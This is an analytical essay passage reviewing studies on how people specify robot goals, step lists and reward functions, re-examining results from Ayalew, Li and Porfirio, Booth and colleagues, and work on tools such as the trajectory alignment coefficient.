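So the robot fetches the mail if the points for the two goals are added together. The paper doesn't say whether they are, but otherwise the robot would have no reason to leave the coffee. The calculation also shows that a "goal" in this study, unlike a planning goal, is a source of points. A program with several goals is therefore a small reward function with preset values.

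### What the four groups achieved

The table gives the average results. Usability is the score on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Confidence is how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 5, that they had programmed the robot correctly.

| Interface | Correct programs | Blocks | Minutes per task | Usability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step sequences | 72.4% | 6.2 | 4.8 | 67.9 | 4.12 |
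| If-then rules | 67.9% | 10.2 | 4.3 | 68.9 | 4.31 |
| Goals only | 59.9% | 2.8 | 5.3 | 61.6 | 4.05 |
| Goals, states and actions | 50.7% | 8.7 | 5.3 | 54.5 | 3.63 |

The full interface had significantly lower accuracy than the other three. Step sequences were also 12 percentage points more accurate than goals only (p = 0.010), while the difference between rules and goals only was not significant. In the abstract, Ayalew and colleagues say goals only performed similarly to both traditional methods, which understates its gap with step sequences.

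Goal-only programs were by far the shortest, with fewer than half as many blocks as step sequences, but writing times did not differ significantly. People writing goals presumably spent more of their time thinking about what to state and less of it dragging blocks. The full interface scored significantly lower on usability than sequences and rules. Goal-only programming scored in between and did not differ significantly from any of the others.

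The comparison between the two goal interfaces is the study's best evidence on how much a person should have to specify. Both interfaces used the same kind of goals and converted them into points the same way. The full interface only added lists that people could get wrong, and accuracy was 9 points lower with it (p = 0.035). About half of the people whose programs were incorrect in the full interface left out an action or a feature that the robot needed. Their other common mistakes were similar to those people made with the goals-only interface.

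### Which tasks suited goals

The paper's *Supplementary Material* compares the interfaces task by task and reports significant differences in four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Significant differences in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Move all toys out of the kitchen, number varies | Sequences and rules beat the full interface |
| Move coffee to one room or mail to another | Sequences beat rules |
| Move three pieces of mail off the porch | Sequences and rules beat both goal interfaces |
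| Move coffee or mail to the kitchen | Sequences and rules beat goals only |

Goals did significantly worse than the traditional methods in only two of the ten tasks, but the study could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage in the other eight. The 409 participants were split across four interfaces and each did three tasks, so only about 30 people did any given task with any given interface. With groups that small, the uncertainty in a difference between two interfaces is roughly 25 percentage points either way.

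The first and third tasks in the table have nearly the same goal. In one, the robot should end up in the kitchen and see no toys, and in the other, on the porch and see no mail. The steps differ a lot, because three pieces of mail can be moved with a fixed list of actions, but an unknown number of toys requires a loop. Goals only may have done comparatively well on the toy task because the steps were harder to write but the goal was not.

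Ayalew and colleagues conclude that goals work better with uncertainty and with tasks that involve many possibilities. They compared pairs of tasks that differed in one feature, such as whether the destination was known in advance. For three of their seven features, the task without the feature was moving coffee or mail to the kitchen, the last task in the table. The goals-only condition did unusually badly on that task, so it would look robust by comparison on almost any other.

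The paper's best example of a task with many possibilities is moving a toy from an unknown room to the playroom. The main paper reports that goals beat only if-then rules on this task (p = 0.015), but the *Supplementary Material* reports no significant differences. The tutorial may also have helped people who used goals. One of its sample tasks was to move a toy from the kitchen to the playroom. Because a goal doesn't include the toy's starting location, the goal people built in the tutorial also fully solved the later task. People who had learned step sequences or rules on the same example still had to work out how to search the house.

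The paper is also inconsistent about tasks with an uncertain starting situation. The text reports that the full interface did worse than sequences and rules, but the results table lists goals only as the interface that did worse. The task-by-task results also show the full interface doing worse, but in the task with the uncertain start, while the text reports the difference in the task without one.

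### What went wrong in the goal-only programs

Two of the researchers together sorted the errors in the incorrect programs by type. One person could make several types of error, so the percentages for the 50 people with incorrect goal-only programs add up to more than 100%.

| Error | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored some of the situations that could occur | 23 | 46% |
| Listed every step as a goal | 17 | 34% |
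| Set no clear priority order | 15 | 30% |
| Stated a goal that doesn't fit what the robot can sense | 10 | 20% |
| Misused "and" | 6 | 12% |
| Stated an impossible goal | 1 | 2% |

The most common error was leaving out part of the task, such as handling the coffee but forgetting the mail. It appears only in the *Supplementary Material*, not in the main paper's account of goal-only mistakes. The error has little to do with goals, because 48% of the people with incorrect step sequences and 45% of those with incorrect rules also made it.

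Listing the steps is more specific to goals, and its effect depends on the priorities. Suppose someone wants the toy moved from the kitchen to the playroom. For the first step, they enter "I am in the kitchen and a toy is in the room" with high priority. For the second, they enter the same goal for the playroom with medium priority. The robot earns 5 points per step by standing next to the toy in the kitchen and only 3 per step after delivering it, so it never moves the toy. With the priorities swapped, it delivers the toy despite the unnecessary goal. The tutorial's coffee example may have encouraged the first version, because it gave high priority to whatever should happen first. That works with the coffee, which stays in the kitchen while the robot fetches the mail, but not when finishing the second step undoes the first.

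The priority error occurred in the task of staying in the kitchen while avoiding a person. A correct program gives high priority to being away from the person and medium priority to being in the kitchen. When the person walks in, staying is worth 3 points and leaving is worth 5, so the robot leaves. With equal priorities, staying and leaving are worth the same, so the robot has no incentive to leave. Joining the two conditions with "and" doesn't fix this, because the robot then earns nothing whether it stays with the person or goes to another room.

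Since each person did three of the ten tasks, only about 30 people in the goal-only group should have had this task. If all 15 priority errors came from it, as the main paper indicates, about half of the people who tried it failed to set a clear order. With three levels instead of numbers, people didn't have to do arithmetic, but they still had to understand that each level matters only relative to the others.

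The errors about sensing come from this particular robot's limitations. A natural goal for the mail task would be "there is no mail on the porch", but the robot can check this only while standing on the porch. The goal therefore has to require the robot to be back there after the last delivery, which was not part of the task description. With the goal "I am in the kitchen and there is mail in the room", the robot would stop after one piece. Ayalew and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory and knowledge of the whole house, so that people no longer need such goals. This would probably raise accuracy with goals without making people better at stating them.

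The error counts are only a rough guide. The percentages for each interface imply that 170 people had incorrect programs, but the *Supplementary Material* gives a total of 147. The count of 50 such people in the goal-only group is also low. About 100 people with three programs each and 59.9% accuracy would have produced about 120 incorrect programs, or more than two for each of the 50. Either half the group got nearly everything wrong and the other half got everything right, or the analysis left some programs out.

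### Why accuracy with goals was higher than in Rani's study

This study measures how accurately people state goals and how much worse they do when they have to specify more. Nobody in it wrote a numerical reward function, so it can't show whether goals or reward functions are easier to get right. The weak results of the full interface don't count against reward functions, because its users had to supply the actions and features of the world, which Rani's participants were given in a table.

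Several differences could explain why people did so much better with goals here, including how they learned about the task. Rani's participants watched a video and had to work out which of the things they saw mattered at the end, whereas Ayalew's participants read a description such as "move a toy from some unknown room to the playroom", which comes close to stating the goal. The jump in goal accuracy in Rani's highlighted-video study supports this explanation.

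Superfluous goals also had a different effect in the goal-only interface than in Rani's study, where a single intermediate fact made the whole goal unachievable. In the goal-only interface, an extra goal added another source of points, unless the person joined it to the first with "and". People could therefore list a step and sometimes still get the right behaviour, as Rani's participants could with reward functions. This may be why only one of the 50 people stated an impossible goal, although 17 listed their steps.

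The two studies also marked answers differently. Ayalew and colleagues ran each program and compared the end state with the expected one, so a robot could take any route. For tasks with random elements, they ran the program five times from different starting states and required the right result every time. For the two tasks without an end, they recorded the positions of the robot and the person over 1,200 steps. Rani and colleagues used a fixed list of facts, but most of their participants' mistakes would have failed under either method, so the difference in marking probably explains only a small part of the gap.

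Participants also had more practice and took longer, at 5.3 minutes per goal-only program compared with 82 seconds per goal in Rani's main study. Some of that time presumably went to running and fixing the program. Ayalew and colleagues report that mistakes often made the robot stand still or do something odd, which a person would notice in a test run. They also note that the interface had no tool for finding the cause, so a person might see that the robot wasn't moving but not know which goal had stopped it.

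A wrong program can also look fine in a test run. If the coffee and the mail are equally likely to appear, a program that handles only the coffee succeeds in half of single runs and has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five of the researchers' runs. This is consistent with the most common error, which was ignoring some of the possible situations. Misleading test runs may help explain why people in the goal-only group rated their confidence at 4.05 out of 5 when four in ten of their programs were wrong.

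The study can't isolate the effect of testing, because all four interfaces let people run their programs. Ayalew and colleagues recorded the number of test runs but don't report whether people who tested more did better.

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It presents Polaris, a tablet program in which people place goals at checkpoints and connect the checkpoints in order. A caregiver's first goal might be that a resident has been told about lunch, and the second that lunch is on the table. A planner fills in the actions, and a separate view shows them before the robot starts. In an evaluation with 32 people, Porfirio and colleagues found evidence that this view helped participants write better programs. If someone puts conflicting goals into one checkpoint, such as holding two items with one arm, Polaris leaves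 that checkpoint and everything after it out of the plan. The mistake with intermediate facts in Rani's study would probably show up in the same way.

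## Why people put steps into their goals

When asked to state an end result, some people describe how to reach it instead. Three quarters of the wrong goals in Rani's main study contained facts that didn't belong in a goal. In the study by Ayalew and colleagues, 17 of the 50 people who wrote wrong goal-only programs entered every step as a goal. The two groups used different interfaces and received different instructions, so the habit probably doesn't come from one confusing interface.

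Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, assumed that people put steps into their goals. Their web interface lets people write out the steps first and then helps them work out which ones they care about. The study is useful here because it records which steps people still want after software has removed them. But Li and Porfirio asked for steps, so a participant's long list was not a mistake, unlike an intermediate fact in a goal.

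### From a list of steps back to a goal

Distill has five phases, which Li and Porfirio illustrate with a nurse who gives a hospital robot some errands:

1. The person describes the task in ordinary words. The nurse might ask the robot to bring a doctor some medication and then see a colleague about lab results.
2. The person builds the task from ready-made actions, such as "grab the ibuprofen", "move to the intensive care unit", "approach the doctor" and "deliver the ibuprofen to the doctor".
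3. Software removes the actions that the robot would work out for itself. The person can put them back or remove more.
4. For each remaining action, the person chooses whether the robot must do exactly that or only bring about the result. If it only matters that the doctor has the ibuprofen, the robot may ask someone else to deliver it.
5. The person sorts what is left into groups. The robot finishes one group before it starts the next, but the order within a group is free.

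If the nurse chooses results over actions and puts everything into one group, the outcome is very close to a planning goal.

The third phase uses a planner to remove steps from the list. For each action, the algorithm computes the best plan for achieving the facts that the action makes true. It then goes backwards through the steps the person wrote before the action and removes each one that also occurs in the plan, in the same order. It stops at the first step that doesn't occur in the plan. The algorithm repeats this procedure until there is nothing left to remove.

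The last action in the nurse's list makes "the doctor has the ibuprofen" true. The best plan for achieving this is to go to the pharmacy, grab the ibuprofen, go to the intensive care unit, approach the doctor and deliver the ibuprofen. That plan already includes the nurse's three earlier steps, so they are removed and only "deliver the ibuprofen to the doctor" remains.

If the nurse had also written "move to the nurses' station" after grabbing the ibuprofen, the algorithm would stop there, because the plan contains no such step. It would leave both the detour and the grabbing step before it in the list, although the robot would have to pick up the ibuprofen anyway. The nurse might have wanted something at the nurses' station or clicked on the wrong room. Li and Porfirio acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't catch such mistakes.

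Shorter lists matter most when something has moved. In another of their examples, a nurse tells the robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient, but the robot meets the patient in the hallway. If it follows the list literally, it continues to room 1201 and then comes back, whereas a robot told only to deliver the medication can go straight to the patient.

### What people wrote and what they kept

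Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people through Prolific. They gave 30 participants a fixed task, in which a patient must end up with ibuprofen and a doctor with an X-ray file. The other 31 made up their own tasks. After exclusions, 28 lists of steps remained for the fixed task and 30 for the made-up tasks.

Of the 28 lists people produced for the fixed task, 21 achieved both results, five achieved one and two achieved neither. The table shows averages for the fixed task first and people's own tasks second. The fixed-task averages cover only the 21 lists that achieved both results.

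| Version of the list | Steps in the list | Steps the robot takes | Steps the robot takes after items move |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 9.5 / 5.9 | 22.3 / 10.7 | 25.1 / 11.5 |
| After the software's cuts | 4.5 / 3.1 | 20.1 / 10.4 | 19.6 / 10.4 |
| After the person's corrections | 3.9 / 3.2 | 19.7 / 9.8 | 21.0 / 9.8 |
| With results in place of actions | 3.9 / 3.2 | 19.1 / 9.6 | 17.8 / 9.5 |

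The software removed about half of the steps. The fixed task needed only two deliveries, so even the shortened lists were on average about twice as long as necessary.

On average, the lists hardly changed in length when people corrected the software's choices, which Li and Porfirio interpret as high agreement. But people made changes in both directions, which the averages don't show. With the fixed task, five of 28 people put back at least one step and ten removed at least one more. With their own tasks, 12 of 30 put back at least one step and nine removed at least one more. Only 16 people left the list unchanged with the fixed task, and only 13 with their own. These counts were calculated from the published percentages, and the paper doesn't give the total number of steps put back.

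Li and Porfirio tested the lists in changed environments by moving the items at random and recomputing the robot's plan. Plans based on the final versions needed 29% fewer steps than those based on the original lists for the fixed task, and 17% fewer for people's own tasks. Most of the gain came from removing steps from the lists, and choosing results over actions added little.

Fewer steps are an improvement only if the person didn't want the extra ones. Li and Porfirio knew which results they had asked for in the fixed task, but they had no such standard for people's own tasks, so a shorter plan for one of those may or may not be closer to what the person meant.

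### Then, next and if

The descriptions in ordinary words from the first phase are better evidence about how people think, because nobody had asked for steps yet. The fixed task joined its two results with "and" and gave no order, yet 23 of the 30 people given it used words such as "then", "next" or "after". Only seven of the 31 people with their own tasks did.

*Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) concludes that, in realistic use, robots can't rely on words like "then" to learn what order people want. This short paper appears to use the same data as *Distill*, so it doesn't confirm the result independently. The difference could also arise because some people's own tasks involved only one errand, which would give them no reason to say "then", but the papers don't report how many errands those tasks contained.

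Only one person in each group used a condition, and Li and Porfirio infer that people naturally describe tasks as a single sequence of steps. But they searched only for "if" and "in case", so they would have missed a condition like "unless the doctor is busy". The fixed task also gave people little reason to think about what might go wrong.

An earlier study suggests that people do think about outside events but describe them as pauses in a sequence. For *Crowdsourcing Task Traces for Service Robotics*, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2023) collected 207 lists of steps for household tasks from 70 people. The lists averaged 6.2 steps, and 61% of the people used a "wait" step, often noting what had to happen before the task could continue.

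A person who imagines one successful run of a task would produce all of this, because a single run has an order and no branches. This could also help explain why so many people in Ayalew's study forgot some of the possible situations.

### Goals against actions

Polaris is a tablet program in which people instruct a robot using only goals, which they connect in order. Porfirio and colleagues tested it with 32 people at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, who had ten minutes to program a robot to help clean up after a dinner. The robot had to bring a dirty cup and plate to the person at the sink, wait until both were on the drying rack and then put them in the cupboard.

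Only 14 people wrote programs that could have achieved at least three of the four objectives. Porfirio and colleagues cite interviews with three participants to suggest that goals are hard to reason about and that actions may come more naturally. But the task also required people to make the robot wait for the washing-up, and leaving out that condition is a different mistake from thinking in actions. Nobody in the study programmed with actions, so it can't show that people would have done better that way.

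In *I presented at the 2024 AAAI Fall Symposium!*, Tran (2024) published a plan for that comparison. Each participant would use an extended version of Polaris with goals only, with actions only and with both available. Tran expected goals to be more concise but take more thought, and actions to be more intuitive but lead to unnecessary steps and longer plans. The planned measures include how reliably the robot completes its task, how long people take to write the program and how much they trust the robot.

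It is unclear whether any results have been published. Tran's home page lists a short report accepted for a 2025 robotics conference but doesn't name its subject. *Distill*, which Tran's supervisor Porfirio wrote with Li, doesn't cite any such results. It cites the Polaris paper and Trafton and Reiser's 1991 study of novice programmers to support the claim that people think in actions. According to Tran's summary of that study, the novices strongly preferred to work forwards from the start. When they had to work backwards from the result, they spent longer planning before they began and found errors harder to repair.

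### Habit, oversight or distrust

People may write steps because they think in procedures, because they don't notice that a fact has stopped being true, or because they don't trust the robot to fill in the gaps.

Procedural thinking is the explanation with the broadest support. Most people put two unordered results into an order, and some of Ayalew's participants listed steps even though the task descriptions came close to stating the goal. But it can't fully explain Rani's results, because people who watched the highlighted videos wrote far more correct goals than people in the main study, even though those videos still showed a procedure from beginning to end.

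Those videos, which only five people watched, are the best evidence that people overlook what has stopped being true. Even if participants only copied down the facts that were still true, they apparently needed help to see which ones those were. But this explanation doesn't apply to the other studies, because someone who writes "grab the ibuprofen" in a list of actions isn't claiming that the robot will still be holding it at the end.

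Distrust matters to some people. One participant in *Distill* expected a robot to "mess up even more" than people do, so cared more about the procedure than the result. Two others mentioned the robot's autonomy as a reason to leave things to it. But only 24 of the 61 participants gave any feedback, so these comments don't show how common either attitude is.

Other data suggest that distrust of robots plays a small part. In a 2023 study by Porfirio and colleagues, people listed steps without knowing they were meant for robots, yet they often included things a robot could work out, such as fetching a cloth before wiping a table. However, the instructions asked for steps and ruled out one-step answers, which weakens this evidence.

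People's responses to the software's cuts are better evidence. If they had listed the steps because they didn't trust the robot, they should have objected when the software removed half the steps. Yet 23 of 28 people restored none with the fixed task, and 18 of 30 restored none with their own tasks. Some may have accepted the default to finish sooner, but 19 people across the two groups took the time to remove even more.

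The most plausible explanation of Rani's result is that people remember the task as a series of steps and don't check each step against the final state before writing it down. Researchers could test this by showing one group the whole video and another group only the first and last frames. If seeing the steps leads people to include intermediate facts, the second group should write fewer of them.

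### What one extra step does

A goal requires all its facts to be true at the same time, while a reward function adds up points from different times. An ordered list, such as the one in Distill or a chain of goals in Polaris, is in between because its results only have to occur one after another. The table shows what happens when someone adds a step to the task of bringing a doctor ibuprofen.

| Extra step | In a goal | In an ordered list | In a reward function |
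|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holds the ibuprofen | No plan exists | No change | No change if the robot can earn the points only once |
| Robot is in intensive care, but the doctor is elsewhere | Delivery, then a pointless trip | A detour before the delivery | A detour only if the points outweigh the delay |

In the first row, the goal and the reward function behave as they did with "holding the suitcase" in the suitcase task. The ordered list is unaffected, because the robot has to hold the ibuprofen at some point anyway.

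The second row depends on the numbers. Suppose the delivery earns 50 points and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the direct route delays the reward by four steps, the delivery is worth 50 × 0.9⁴ = 32.8 points. A detour through intensive care that adds two steps reduces this to 50 × 0.9⁶ = 26.6. If the robot reaches intensive care after two steps and earns a one-off bonus there, the detour is worthwhile only when the bonus is above about 7.7 points. A 2-point bonus, added because the step seemed to belong to the task, would not change the robot's route. Someone who wanted the robot to visit intensive care would have to set a larger bonus.

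### Steps that people really want

Some steps that look redundant express a preference about how the robot should do the task. In *Distill*, one participant given the fixed task wanted the patient to get the medication before any files went to the staff, although the instructions set no order. Another, who made up their own task, wanted medication to go directly to the doctor because of liability. In the lunch example from Porfirio and colleagues, the order of the two goals matters because residents must eat in their rooms.

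The wording of a request is an unreliable guide to such preferences. Among people with their own tasks, 22 used at least one word that suggested an order or a grouping, such as "then" or "and". Only 13 of them sorted the task in a way that matched any of those words, even though Li and Porfirio counted a single match as enough.

Distill's algorithm removes a step if the planner would include it anyway, given where everything is now, so it doesn't identify preferences either. If only the pharmacy has ibuprofen, the algorithm removes "move to the pharmacy." If someone later leaves ibuprofen at the nurses' station, the robot gets it there instead. That saves time if any ibuprofen will do, but if the hospital requires medication to come from the pharmacy, the algorithm has removed the instruction that would have prevented the mistake. The test with moved items would count both cases as improvements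 because it measures only the number of steps.

People put steps back more often in tasks they had made up themselves (40%) than in the fixed task (18%). We would expect this if some of the steps expressed real preferences, since people presumably care more about how a robot does a task they chose. But the difference could have other causes, because the groups were small and people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Li and Porfirio mention one person who lengthened the robot's plan from eight steps to ten by putting a step back. They treat this as a risk of letting people intervene, but the person may have wanted the two extra steps.

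To find out, the interface could ask whether the person would still want the step if the result came about without it. Distill's fourth phase does almost this, but only for steps still in the list by then. If the answer is yes and the step leaves nothing behind in the final state, a plain goal can't express the request. The person then needs an ordered list, or a reward function that gives enough points for the step to be worth doing once but not repeating.

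## How well experts design reward functions, and what helps them

Even people who work with reward functions have trouble choosing points that make a step worth doing once but not worth repeating. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simple task. Sixteen (53%) wrote one that made something other than the intended behaviour optimal.

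Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the previous year. Of these, 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error, and seven had seen a machine exploit a loophole in it.

### Four numbers to choose

The experiment used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water and drink.

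A planning goal can't express this task, because the final state doesn't show how much the agent has eaten. The study therefore can't show whether the experts would have done better with goals.

The experts had to assign points to four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. A simple correct answer is 1 point for each of the two states without hunger and 0 for the other two. The total then equals the number of steps the agent spends not hungry, which is the true measure of success.

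The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, but seven were undergraduates. People could qualify by passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth. In an hour, each person chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. The ten people whose agents performed best earned a bonus. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid, but the researchers then switched to a 4 × 4 grid because they saw those participants struggle.

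Booth and colleagues graded the reward functions with value iteration, as Rani and colleagues later did. A reward function passed if its best behaviour kept the agent fed for as long as the best behaviour under the true measure, wherever the food and water were. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when the food and water were close together in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

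Some experts may never have seen the difficult case, in which the food and water are in opposite corners. The food and water moved to random corners each time someone trained a new agent, and only four of the 12 possible placements were opposite. A person who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing any of those four.

### Why sensible scores gave the wrong total

Most of the experts (83%) chose the points by judging how good each state was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. Another submitted a milder version of the same idea.

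| State | First expert | Second expert | True measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first expert's reward function, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 points per step without ever eating. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid. On an average successful trip, the agent spends ten steps hungry but not thirsty, nine steps neither hungry nor thirsty, one step thirsty only, and nine steps walking back hungry and thirsty. The total is

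10 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 = 2.65.

That is 0.09 points per step over 29 steps, less than a third of what the agent earns by staying at the water. About 61% of trips go even worse, because the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

The next table gives the average points per step with those failed trips included. These figures are calculated from the rules of the world and are not in the paper. The calculation assumes that the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty, that constant drinking prevents thirst, and that all steps count equally.

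| Behaviour | First expert | Second expert | True measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fetch food 3 steps away | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Fetch food 9 steps away | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The second expert's reward function makes fetching food worthwhile only when it is near. This matches the grading, in which the function passed with adjacent corners and failed with opposite ones.

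Changing the first expert's 0.3 to 0 would not fix the problem. The successful trip would then earn 9 − 0.35 − 9 = −0.35 points, while staying at the water would earn 0. The penalty for walking back hungry and thirsty cancels out the points for eating. One participant noticed this during the session and said they were penalising that state too much. If both hungry states earn 0, the same trip earns 8.65 points, which is more than the agent gets for staying at the water.

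Only 30% of the experts mentioned that points accumulate over time. The second expert, who was one of them, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect points at the water. Yet this expert still submitted 0.5 for that state. The form may have encouraged such answers, since a box for each state looks a lot like a rating scale.

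### Reward functions that suit only one way of learning

Nearly all experts (97%) added points beyond the true measure to help the agent learn, a practice known as reward shaping. Shaping is useful when an agent rarely earns points and so learns little from its early attempts. It wasn't necessary here, because all the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone.

Shaping also risks what Booth and colleagues call overfitting, where a reward function may work well with the learning algorithm and settings its designer used but badly with others. To test this, they trained agents with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action from experience. They counted how many steps the agents spent not hungry over 2,000 training runs of 200 steps, then changed one setting and repeated the process.

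They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, which determine how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates. They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions the experts had written, and found values between −0.08 and 0.25. A reward function's success under one setting therefore barely predicted its success under another.

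One reward function gave 0.1 points for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents spent about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. These are averages over 1,000 repetitions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the other extreme cases were partly luck. One expert's reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another, averaged over ten repetitions. In 30 further repetitions, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but it shrank because the researchers had picked the most extreme result.

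The experiments with discount factors also mix two problems. Some reward functions may have specified the wrong task under one of the settings, because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, as it did in the suitcase task. Others may have specified the right task but made it slow to learn. The researchers excluded only reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water.

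Reward functions close to the true measure seem to have been more robust. The best one at a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 points when the agent wasn't hungry and −0.05 when it was. This is the true measure multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, a change that doesn't affect the best behaviour because every run lasts 200 steps. At a discount factor of 0.5, it did about as well as the reward function that had come first there, and at 0.8 it did better than the one that had come first. With two of the four algorithms, the true measure itself was the best of the 107 reward functions. But being close to the true measure didn't guarantee a good result, since with a higher learning rate the 0.5 and −0.05 version scored about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the best alternative.

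The evidence that the experts themselves overfitted is weaker. Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) did. They counted an expert as overfitting if a reward function the person had tried and rejected beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps with any of three algorithms. That margin is only four steps per 200-step run, averaged over 5,000 training runs, and a rejected function had to reach it with only one of the algorithms. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share was 11 of 24 (46%). Neither test used the algorithm and settings the expert had chosen, so neither shows that the submitted function was especially well suited to them.

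### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Trial and error is also common in published research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues surveyed papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. According to Booth and colleagues, every surveyed paper reported that its reward function was designed by trial and error. Shi and Knox cite the survey as finding several recurring faults in the reward functions, including redundant terms and rankings of behaviours that differ from people's.

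A simple check for the ranking fault is to compare a few outcomes by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points,

which is more than it earns by staying parked. Most people would rather leave such a car parked.

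With a reward of 10 for a good trip and a penalty of 50 for a crash, driving is worthwhile whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To make driving worthwhile only below one crash per million trips, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. People are unlikely to arrive at that number by asking how bad a crash is compared with a good trip. As in Hungry Thirsty, each number seems reasonable by itself, and the mistake becomes visible only when someone works out the total.

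### Designing for one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes and tests a remedy for reward functions that work in one environment but fail in another. A person writes a separate reward function for each environment, and software combines them by treating each one as evidence of what the person wants, an idea known as inverse reward design.

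Ratner and colleagues tested the method with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Thirty people saw five grid maps with different types of terrain and used sliders to set the points for each type. Another 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants saw the path the robot should take and tried to reproduce it with their settings. Everyone did this twice, once with a separate reward function for each environment and once with a single one for all of them.

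On average across the two studies, people needed 51% less time with the separate functions. The robot also behaved better in new environments, where its regret (the true reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour) was 70% lower. On the grid maps, people's average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

The order of the tasks probably doesn't explain the result. In the grid study, everyone used separate functions first, so any benefit from practice would have helped the other method. In the robot-arm study, the researchers varied the order. But they computed every target path from a hidden reward function, so a correct answer always existed. In practice, designers can't be sure that one exists, and they also have to decide what the robot should do.

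In further experiments, the benefit was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two methods performed about equally when each map contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, people did not save a significant amount of time, although the resulting behaviour was still better.

Separate design might have helped some of the experts in Hungry Thirsty, since 11 of them had a reward function that worked when the food was close but not when it was far away. But they would still have had to write one that worked for the distant food, which is difficult. Ratner and colleagues found that separate design is almost as hard as joint design when few reward functions work in each environment.

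### Checking a reward function before training

Other aids help people find mistakes before they train a machine. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours. The person compares pairs of behaviours, the software compares the same pairs by total reward, and the coefficient is

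(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The driving example has four options: a safe trip, staying parked, a 10% risk of a crash and a certain crash. They form six pairs, and the reward function ranks one of them in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

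Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners. Participants saw two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. The functions came from those people had written in the earlier study and rescaled versions of them. A choice counted as successful if agents trained with the chosen function performed better than agents trained with the other.

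Participants succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They succeeded 93% of the time with the coefficient and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also reported a lower workload. They seemed to decide faster, but the time differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the measured time didn't include producing the ranking.

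The success rate was high partly because the coefficient made the task easy. The "expert" ranking came from the true measure of success, which was also used to judge the trained agents' performance. Participants could therefore do well by choosing the function with the higher coefficient, without understanding either function. The study is better evidence that the coefficient identifies good reward functions than that it helps people design them.

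In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to design a reward function themselves. They had to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient.

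Agents trained with reward functions from participants who had the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other group. Participants who had the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower.

The difference in landings is large but uncertain. The five people without the coefficient averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Those figures are possible only if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person had succeeded as often, the group's average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

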